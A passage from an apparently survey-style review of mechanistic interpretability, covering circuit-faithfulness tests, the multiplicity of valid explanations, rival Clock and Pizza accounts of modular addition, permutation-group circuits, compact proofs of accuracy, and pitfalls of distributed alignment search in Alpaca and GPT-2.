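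Three papers from 2026 found similar problems. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues compared two ways to test a circuit made of connections. One keeps only the selected connections, and the other keeps every outgoing connection of any part where a selected one starts. The looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* examined the effect of sentence wording. One method's circuit for GPT-2, found on sentences that repeat the second name, scored −0.12 on that kind of sentence and 0.20 on sentences that repeat the first. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* constructed pairs of equally large circuits in which the one that reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well gets the better faithfulness score. In such cases, a better search for high-scoring circuits does not help, because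 the score favours the wrong circuit.

These scores all come from samples of inputs, but Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove bounds that hold for every input in a region. They study replacement networks, which are trained to imitate a layer of a language model with parts that are easier to interpret. They call a replacement faithful if none of its output values differs from the layer's by more than a small δ anywhere in a region around a sentence, including versions of the sentence with synonyms. For GPT-2, they found a substantial gap at every layer, with larger gaps in later layers. Retraining the replacement for one layer cut the proven bound by about 90%, but they could guarantee that only two or three of its 20 most active features would stay the same. Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction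 for 21% of the sentences when a synonym replaced a single word. Such a bound is a stronger guarantee than an average, but another replacement with different features could also satisfy it.

### Counting the explanations

Several explanations may pass the same test equally well, which is called non-identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is by training networks small enough to test every possible explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

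They first looked for circuits and then for the algorithms those circuits could implement. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and kept those that made no mistakes. Then they tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A reading of a circuit divides each neuron's activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1, and each gate has to give the right value from the neurons before it. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 readings in total.

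They also worked from algorithms to circuits, starting with two formulas for XOR. For each formula, they searched for neurons that could hold its intermediate values with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each formula.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The reading counts are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

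The counts fell as networks were trained to compute more gates at once, up to four, and showed no clear change beyond that. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations of a system can be true together if they answer different questions or use different levels of detail. They therefore call two explanations incompatible if both explanations have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

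### How many of them really differ

Many of these explanations could be variants of one another. This can be checked for one circuit from another XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues list all 24 of its readings. The circuit has two neurons in each hidden layer and one output neuron. The boundaries between 0 and 1 in the list imply that each hidden neuron has three ranges of activation, for zero, one or two inputs being 1. A logic gate has only two values, so a reading must assign the same value to two of the three ranges. The table shows the options for one neuron in the first layer.

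| Inputs that are 1 | Activation | Boundary at −0.003 | Boundary at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Highest | 1 | 1 |
| One | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Lowest | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | NAND ("not both") | NOR ("neither") |

This is the same ambiguity as in the device with three voltage levels.

Other readings use the same boundaries but name different gates. One reading treats a neuron in the second layer as "NAND or NOR", and another treats it as a copy of the NAND neuron. The two differ only if NOR is 1 while NAND is 0, which no input can produce. If we count readings as the same when they give every neuron the same value on every input, the 24 readings reduce to six. A single description with three-valued variables covers all six. In this description, the hidden neurons encode how many inputs are 1, and the output neuron is on when exactly one input is 1. The large count in this circuit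 therefore comes mostly from the rule that every variable must have two values.

However, the readings that merge differ in whether the output depends on one or both neurons in the second layer. Swapping one neuron's value between inputs could create a combination of values for which they predict different outputs, and the network's actual output would then be evidence against some of them. The search for readings did not include such swaps.

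The search for mappings covered 56 formulas for XOR, and only four had a perfect mapping in this network, with twelve mappings in total. One formula is "not both, and at least one", and another is "not (both or neither)". Their mappings use the same neurons, with 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two formulas form a similar pair and add a redundant second check that at least one input is 1. If mappings that differ only by this exchange are counted as one, the twelve reduce to six. These six differ mostly in which neurons they use, because two neurons in the first layer both store whether at least one input is 1.

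The objection about variants is therefore largely right about the algorithm in this network, although one example cannot show how far the other counts would shrink. Claims that different neurons store the same fact can all be true. They conflict only if each means that no other neuron stores it, which a test of completeness could check. But the 85 circuits had to pass only the test of faithfulness. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria may help, including a causal justification for leaving parts out. They doubt that simplicity would be enough, since it is hard to dismiss a quite different explanation just for having one extra neuron.

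*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two sources of non-identifiability that need different remedies. With underspecification, the data are too weak for researchers to choose between explanations, and limiting which explanations are allowed can help. With overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, like the paths P and Q, and researchers need more targeted interventions to find them all. Preferring the simplest explanation would make matters worse here by hiding one of the paths.

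### Larger networks

Tiny networks that compute one gate may also be unrepresentative. Méloux and colleagues addressed this by studying a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It has 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by a final part with layers of three neurons. They found 3,209 perfect circuits, all in the final part, which is about the size of the XOR networks. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be joined to each of the 3,209, so the full network has at least that many. The counting argument is sound, but this is a limited test of a larger network because the researchers chose the narrow final layers themselves.

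Bayat Makou and colleagues provide better evidence from five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task that requires copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They grouped words by frequency, ran the same circuit-finding method three times on each set, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare words were larger, but further tests suggest that the models process rare and common words similarly. Connections found with only one set of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In interchange interventions, activations from one set of words worked in place of those from another.

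To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In these models, the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The Pythia result therefore shows that non-uniqueness isn't confined to toy networks, but also that dozens of different circuits can be samples of a single mechanism. However, the tests could miss small effects, and they did not look at individual features inside a head or layer.

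*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable in function. The two findings need not conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, whereas changing the method can alter the task a circuit has to perform, as Miller and colleagues showed for ablation.

Whether an answer has alternative circuits also seems to depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that researchers might report as responsible for a language model's answer and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

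There is also a mathematical reason to expect many circuits in large models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the number of connections that some circuits must produce almost the same final activations. Thirty connections have more than a billion subsets. If the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, small differences in those activations do not change the answer. The proof covers only faithfulness and does not show how many of these circuits would pass a test of completeness.

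### The cost of checking

The same growth in numbers limits how thoroughly researchers can apply the tests. The completeness test covers every subset of a circuit, and a circuit of 26 heads has over 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. The worst failures came from the search designed to find them, which shows that passing on random subsets was weak evidence of completeness.

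Some explanations are computationally hard to check. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) considers a simple kind, a set of input values that guarantees the network's answer whatever the other inputs are. In a network that computes OR, "the first input is 1" is such a set. For networks with a single layer, fast methods can check a proposed set and find out whether a set of a given size exists. For networks with several layers, checking a proposed set is coNP-complete, so all known methods take exponentially long in the worst case. Finding out whether a set of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which theorists generally believe to be harder still.

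These results concern inputs rather than circuits, and a trained network may not resemble the worst case. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham have studied the complexity of finding circuits, and Méloux and colleagues cite their work as a reason to think that the evidence may never be enough to identify a single explanation.

### Comparing interpretations through their implementations

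If many explanations are variants of one another, researchers need a rule for when two of them are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this rule, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" are the same interpretation of an XOR network, if we may exchange 0 and 1. Researchers can also use the rule to ask whether two networks run the same algorithm without first identifying the algorithm.

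Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample. They take a network, find the parts that do not matter for the task, and alter them. Each altered copy should still have the original's interpretation. To compare two networks, they check whether each one's activations are closer to those of its own altered copy or to those of the other network. Closeness here means how well a linear function can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two networks have the same interpretation, neither outcome should be more likely. In n rounds there are 2n comparisons. If a network is closer to its own copy in s of them, the score is

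1 − |s/n − 1|.

When the networks are always closer to their own copies, s is 2n and the score is 0. When this happens half the time, s is n and the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose solutions they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same solution had high scores. Pairs with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting solution averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

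Sun and Toneva then compared language models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and Pythia models another. The similarity scores fit those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

The method still depends on some of the choices it might seem to avoid. Researchers must already know which parts of a network do not matter, and for the language models that knowledge came from published circuits, whose boundaries can change with the type of ablation used. The measure of closeness is linear, so two networks could store the same variables in different non-linear codes and appear unrelated. Sun and Toneva also tie each interpretation to a chosen level of description, because they found that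 the definition of equivalence gives absurd results without one. A high score shows only that two networks work alike, so a researcher still has to analyse one of them to learn what either does.

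## Fully analysed small networks: rival accounts of modular addition and group multiplication

Researchers have analysed some small networks far more thoroughly than any language model, down to the role of each neuron. Most of these networks do arithmetic with so few possible inputs that a researcher can test every one. Even so, careful researchers have disagreed about which algorithms the networks run.

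The best-studied task is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Many experiments use a clock with 59 hours, numbered 0 to 58, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. The network is usually a one-layer transformer. It scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score.

### Adding angles: the Clock

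In 2023, while studying how general methods replace memorised answers during training, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such a network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock. It has three steps:

1. Turn the two numbers into angles x and y, and represent each by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
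2. Find the point at the angle x + y, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. Give each candidate answer, with angle z, the score cos(x + y − z). This is largest when z is the angle of the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 1 and 2, the network represents 1 by the point (0.87, 0.50) and 2 by the point (0.50, 0.87). The identities give a cosine of 0.87 × 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.87 = 0 and a sine of 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.87 × 0.87, which is 1 except for rounding error. This is the point for 3, at 90 degrees. The answer 3 gets a score of 1, while 2 and 4 get 0.87 and 9 gets −1.

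The right answer, 3, scores only 0.13 more than 4, so networks use several circles at once. Suppose each hour is 150 degrees on a second circle. Then 3 and 4 are almost opposite each other, so 3 still scores 1 but 4 scores −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for 3 and 0 for 4. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight circles, each with its own frequency, the number of times the numbers go round the circle.

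### Adding points: the Pizza

The Clock's second step multiplies coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. An ordinary transformer can do this with attention, which multiplies the information from each position by a weight that depends on the input. Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer with constant attention. This transformer can only add the two numbers' coordinates before passing the result to its neurons. It still learned the task, and they concluded that it used a different method, the Pizza.

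The Pizza starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two points. Two more identities show where the midpoint is:

- cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)
- sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) sin((x + y)/2)

Halving both gives the midpoint's coordinates:

cos((x − y)/2) × (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2)).

The coordinates on the right give a point on the circle at half the angle of the sum. The factor on the left depends only on the difference between the inputs and determines how far the midpoint is from the centre. If this factor is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre from that point. All input pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums cut the disc into slices like a pizza.

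The network still has to double the half-angle. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ordinary neurons can compute an absolute value. Taking absolute values removes the sign of the factor but not its size, so the two methods give different scores:

- Clock: cos(x + y − z)
- Pizza: |cos((x − y)/2)| × cos(x + y − z)

The table shows the scores for the right answer on a 12-hour clock.

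| Inputs | Right answer | Midpoint | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | (0.68, 0.68) | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 and 10 | 3 | (−0.18, −0.18) | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a Pizza with one circle cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with constant attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every question wrong when the inputs differed by certain amounts.

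The network has this weakness however it doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues proved that any weighted sum of the four coordinates contains the factor cos((x − y)/2) if it gives matching coordinates of the two inputs the same weight. So if a network adds the points before its first nonlinear step, the input each neuron receives from that circle contains this factor.

### Measurements that separate them

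Zhong and colleagues used these differences to define two measurements. One of these, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the first number's representation and to small changes in the second's. The responses are the same in the Pizza, where only the sum of the two points matters, but usually differ in the Clock, where the effect of changing one number depends on the other.

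Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among input pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is low for the Pizza algorithm, where the difference between the inputs accounts for most of the variation.

| Measurement | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
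| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with various mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. With more ordinary attention, the measurements shifted from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more of it before they shifted. However, this classification covers only networks that place the numbers on circles, as about a third of their one-layer transformers did. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of those unexplained.

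Even a network with constant attention can look like a Clock from its outputs alone. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, fitted both formulas to the scores of such a network. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula only 86%. The Clock formula fitted better because most neurons also contain a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(x − y) × cos(x + y − z) to the scores. This term raises the right answer's score for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, where the Pizza alone would give zero, and lowers the already high score for equal numbers. The total therefore depends much less on the difference between the inputs.

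Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra circles but thought they mattered little to the final predictions. They had fitted the formulas to one circle at a time, where the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement and differ only in their level of description. One who describes only the total scores could call the network a Clock, while one who follows the main circles through it would call it a Pizza.

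### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second narrows it down to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. To add numbers modulo 91, we can therefore add them modulo 7 and modulo 13 and combine the results.

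Each of these lists is a coset. On a 66-hour clock, the peaks of a wave with frequency 11 also form a coset: 0, 6, 12 and so on. On a 67-hour clock, most of that wave's peaks fall between whole numbers, but a neuron that follows the wave still responds to the whole numbers near them. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and several frequencies together identify the answer. The team proved that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found this growth in Clock, Pizza and simpler networks.

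This dispute is about the level of description. McCracken and colleagues point out that they use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, while earlier researchers used it for what a network does with one frequency. They compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. Both descriptions can be true, so finding a shared abstract algorithm does not refute the distinction between Clock and Pizza.

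The approximate-coset account also covers more networks partly because it requires less of them. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron that follows a wave is active on an approximate coset. Their evidence therefore mostly shows that neurons follow waves and that a few frequencies are enough, which people who distinguish Clock from Pizza can accept. Networks trained on addition modulo 66 provide more specific support, because they favoured frequencies that match exact cosets.

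Several of the same researchers later disputed whether trained networks run the Clock. If a network runs the Clock, its attention layer should produce points on the rim of the circle, at the angle of the sum. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to neurons of a single frequency in one Clock network and one Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the two types of attention also led to very similar patterns of neuron activity. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

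Their appendices support the more qualified conclusion that networks with ordinary attention seem to run mostly the Pizza, with some of the Clock's multiplication mixed in. Some neurons in these networks also received a term that depends directly on the sum, as the Clock requires. Gradient symmetricity still differed strongly between networks with constant and ordinary attention, although neither of Zhong and colleagues' measurements separated every pair of networks.

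Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also include networks that receive the two points side by side instead of added together. These networks keep all four coordinates, so their points form a torus (the surface of a ring) rather than a disc. In the researchers' view, all these networks compute the same map, from two angles to their sum, through different intermediate steps. But that is a weak sense of "the same algorithm", since pair-comparison and first-item also compute the same function through different intermediate steps.

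He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, offer another account of the whole network. Each neuron gives a noisy indication of the right sum, and the neurons' waves start at evenly spread points, so the noise cancels out, a process they call majority voting. Yip and colleagues had found the same even spread but described it as a way of approximating an integral. The two accounts are compatible, because both explain how a sum over many imperfect neurons comes close to the right formula. Researchers also still use the older description. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) mentions both the Clock–Pizza distinction and the evidence against it, and takes Nanda and colleagues' algorithm as its reference.

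### Multiplication with the right labels

For modular multiplication, the disagreement was about variables. In 2024, Hiroki Furuta and colleagues reported that networks trained on this task use waves of all frequencies, with no simple pattern like the one in addition networks. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes the difference to how researchers had labelled the numbers. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7:

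| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 2 is the second power of 3 and 6 is the third. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up the fifth power of 3, which is 5. This is correct, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo 7 is therefore the same as adding their exponents on a six-hour clock. If a network runs the Clock on the exponents, its waves look simple when the numbers are listed by exponent and irregular when they are listed by size.

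Sutter and colleagues proved that relabelling can also create false matches. That is less of a concern here because the labels come from number theory, without reference to the network, and contain no answers worked out for particular swaps. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the approach to moduli for which some multiplications cannot be undone. For these moduli, separate sets of waves for separate classes of numbers explain much of the network's output.

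### Permutations: matrices or cosets

A permutation rearranges a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and we multiply two permutations by carrying out one after the other. Mathematicians call this system S₅. Like modular addition, it is a group, which means, among other things, that every step can be undone.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks learn group multiplication by a generalisation of the Clock. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the permutations. In their account, the network finds the matrices for the inputs x and y and multiplies them. To score a candidate answer z, it multiplies the result by the inverse of z's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. If z is correct, the final matrix is the identity, which has the largest possible diagonal sum.

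Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons respond alike to all permutations in the same coset, such as those that send the first object to the third position. In their account, the network finds the answer by using which cosets the permutations belong to.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both patterns were real but neither account explained how the neurons work together. A simplified version of their circuit for three objects shows what was missing. If y swaps positions 1 and 2, and x then swaps positions 2 and 3, the object at position 1 moves to 2 and then to 3, the object at 2 ends up at 1, and the object at 3 ends up at 2.

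The circuit has one neuron for each pair of start position i and end position j. The neuron compares the position to which y sends i with the position from which x sends an object to j. If the position for x is larger, the neuron's value is the difference between the two. Otherwise, it is zero. The network subtracts this value from the score of every answer that sends i to j. When the two positions are equal, the product sends i to j and the network subtracts nothing from those scores.

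For the neuron with start 1 and end 2, for example, y sends 1 to 2 while x sends 3 to 2, so the network subtracts 1 from the total of every answer that sends 1 to 2. The totals for all six possible answers are as follows.

| Where the answer sends 1, 2 and 3 | Total subtracted |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 (correct) | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 |

The neurons in this circuit respond the same way to all permutations that send i to the same place, which is the pattern Stander and colleagues saw. Their inputs are also weighted sums of the entries in permutation matrices, which is the pattern Chughtai and colleagues saw. The dispute was therefore mostly about which variables to use, and explaining the circuit requires both descriptions. The dispute also involved a factual question, whether the neurons multiply matrices. In this circuit, they compare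 positions instead.

The circuit also explained why networks in the earlier results learned one representation of S₅ much more often than another, although both use 4 × 4 matrices. Wu and colleagues calculated that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the more common representation and at least 100 for the other.

Stander and colleagues used interventions to test the coset account, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network for which that account could not be true. Wu and colleagues therefore turned to mathematical proof for a stricter test.

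### Proof length as a measure of an explanation

A researcher who understands how a network works should be able to prove something about its accuracy without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this idea to measure explanations. They write a program that takes the network's weights, uses the explanation to reduce computation, and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can lower the guaranteed figure but not inflate it. An explanation is better if the guarantee is closer to the true accuracy or the proof is shorter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes these two criteria as the explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

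Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that receives the most. The table compares three of the proofs, with length measured in arithmetic operations.

| What the proof uses | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it runs every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
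| The network's division into separate paths, and the small effect of word order | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also, that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 70.2% | 2 million |

Proofs that used more of the explanation could be shorter, but their guarantees were weaker because the explanation was not perfectly accurate. Within some types of proof, guarantees were stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

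Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅. Running every input took 2.20 seconds per network, while the proof based on their circuit took 0.75. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but for about half it guaranteed only an accuracy close to zero. They inspected these failures and found that many of the networks departed from the circuit, for instance because some necessary neurons were missing. All 100 networks showed both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, so those patterns alone would not have revealed these departures.

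The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. This is good evidence that the coset account is incomplete, but it doesn't show that it is false. Wu and colleagues note that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves judgement, and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. Such choices can change the guarantee a lot. Gross and colleagues' 70.2% guarantee would have been 34.9% without one algebraic trick for combining estimates, with about the same number of operations.

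Researchers who use this measure must also decide whether a guarantee of 95% accuracy from 34 million operations is better than one of 70% from 2 million. People who compare probes face the same problem when they weigh accuracy against complexity. Because the guarantee concerns only accuracy, a short proof does not show that its description is the only correct one, or that it is at the right level.

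A proof must also allow for the worst case in anything an explanation leaves out. Yip and colleagues explained the Pizza's neurons as rectangles whose total area approximates the area under a curve. For the four main frequencies of one network, the approximation was wrong by 3–5%, but the fast version of their proof could guarantee only that the error was below 48–70%. Gross and colleagues found that when they simplified several matrices separately, the possible errors multiplied until the guarantee was worthless, although the actual errors were small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks. If so, even a correct account of a large network's algorithm might not lead to a short proof of the network's accuracy.

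## Interventions on language models: searching for variables named in advance

Language models are too large for the neuron-by-neuron analysis that researchers applied to modular addition. Many researchers instead propose an algorithm and then search the model for the algorithm's variables, a strategy that Méloux and colleagues call "what-then-where". The usual tool, distributed alignment search, returns the best match it can find for any variable the researcher names, so the researcher needs some way to tell whether the model uses that variable.

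### Price comparison in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, ran one of the first searches of this kind in a general-purpose language model. The model was Alpaca, which had 7 billion parameters and is now long out of date. Each prompt told it to answer yes if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers considered four algorithms:

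- The lower-limit algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit, then works out the answer from that result, the price and the upper limit.
- The two-limit algorithm checks the price against each limit separately and answers yes if it passes both checks.
- The midpoint algorithm finds the middle of the range and answers yes if the price is no further from it than half the width of the range.
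- The range algorithm stores both limits as a single value and compares the price with it in one step.

All four algorithms always give the right answer, so we can distinguish them only by swapping values. Suppose the base input has a price of $9.50 and a range of $1.30 to $8.55, so its answer is no. The source input has a price of $5.00 and a range of $3.00 to $7.00. If we give the two-limit algorithm the source's value for "the price is below the upper limit", its answer for the base changes to yes. If we give the range algorithm the source's range, its answer is still no, because $9.50 is outside that range too.

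Wu and colleagues used a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many rotated axes each variable needs. They searched seven layers at several positions in the prompt and took the best score for each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Best score | Approximate score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Two limits | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
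| Range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two algorithms scored at least as high as Alpaca's accuracy, which is roughly the most one could expect. The lower-limit algorithm scored slightly higher, but Alpaca may still check the upper limit, since a model that checks both limits also checks the lower one, and two variables are harder to align than one. The matches were strongest in the tenth layer just after the price, and again at the end of the prompt, so Alpaca seems to make the comparison early and copy the result forward. Each variable needed about 5–10% of the axes, or 200 to 400 out of 4,096.

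The researchers then tested whether the match held in new conditions. They learned a rotation for the lower-limit algorithm on prompts with the range $5.49 to $8.49 and applied it unchanged to the range $2.51 to $5.51. The score was 0.94 on the original range and 0.95 on the new one. For the two-limit algorithm, the score fell only to 0.83, both when they put unrelated text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". With the new answer words, the match got worse mainly in the last few layers at the final position, where Alpaca has probably begun to turn the result into a particular word.

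A control with an untrained model shows why it matters to test matches under new conditions. Wu and colleagues randomized the weights of LLaMA, the model from which Alpaca was made. The randomized model could not do the task, yet the search found matches that scored up to 0.69, about the score for always giving the most common answer. They could even find directions that made the model output "dog" and "give" in place of "yes" and "no". But the model's score fell to zero on every test with new conditions.

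Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the search could miss a variable that Alpaca stores non-linearly, and that even an algorithm with a perfect score might not be the only correct one. Later work raised the more basic doubt that a swap can have exactly the predicted effect even when the model doesn't use the variable.

### A direction made of two others

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first, h₁, is 1 for one type of sentence and −1 for another, but it has no effect on the rest of the network. The second, h₂, would make one answer more likely if it were positive and the other if it were negative, but it is zero for every ordinary input. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

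To swap along a direction v of length 1, we measure how far the source and the base lie along v and move the base by the difference:

h_new = h_base + (p_source − p_base) v,

where p is the position of an activation along v. The table shows three swaps for the base (−1, 0) and the source (1, 0).

| Direction of the swap | New activation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ alone | (1, 0) | None, because nothing reads h₁ |
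| h₂ alone | (−1, 0) | None, because h₂ is zero in both runs |
| Diagonal, halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (0, 1) | A push towards the first answer |

If we exchange base and source, the diagonal swap gives (0, −1) and pushes towards the second answer. The information about the type of sentence comes from h₁, while the effect on the answer comes from h₂, and only the swap connects them. A researcher who tried only the diagonal would wrongly conclude that it stores the type of sentence and that the network uses it to choose an answer. Distributed alignment search searches for any direction that produces the predicted answers, so it may well find the diagonal.

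Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 small, using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second. They searched for it in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output, and in the eighth layer's MLP, a block of ordinary neurons. According to Wang and colleagues' analysis of the circuit, this MLP contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected from the output.

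They scored each swap by how much it reduced the model's margin in favour of the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the average margin now favours the wrong name, which is what a successful swap should achieve here.

| What they swapped | Reduction in margin | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
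| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected from the output, so the researchers removed the part of the direction there that the three name-mover heads ignore, which made little difference to the effect. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction in the MLP with an even stronger effect, and that direction cannot reflect anything the MLP had learned.

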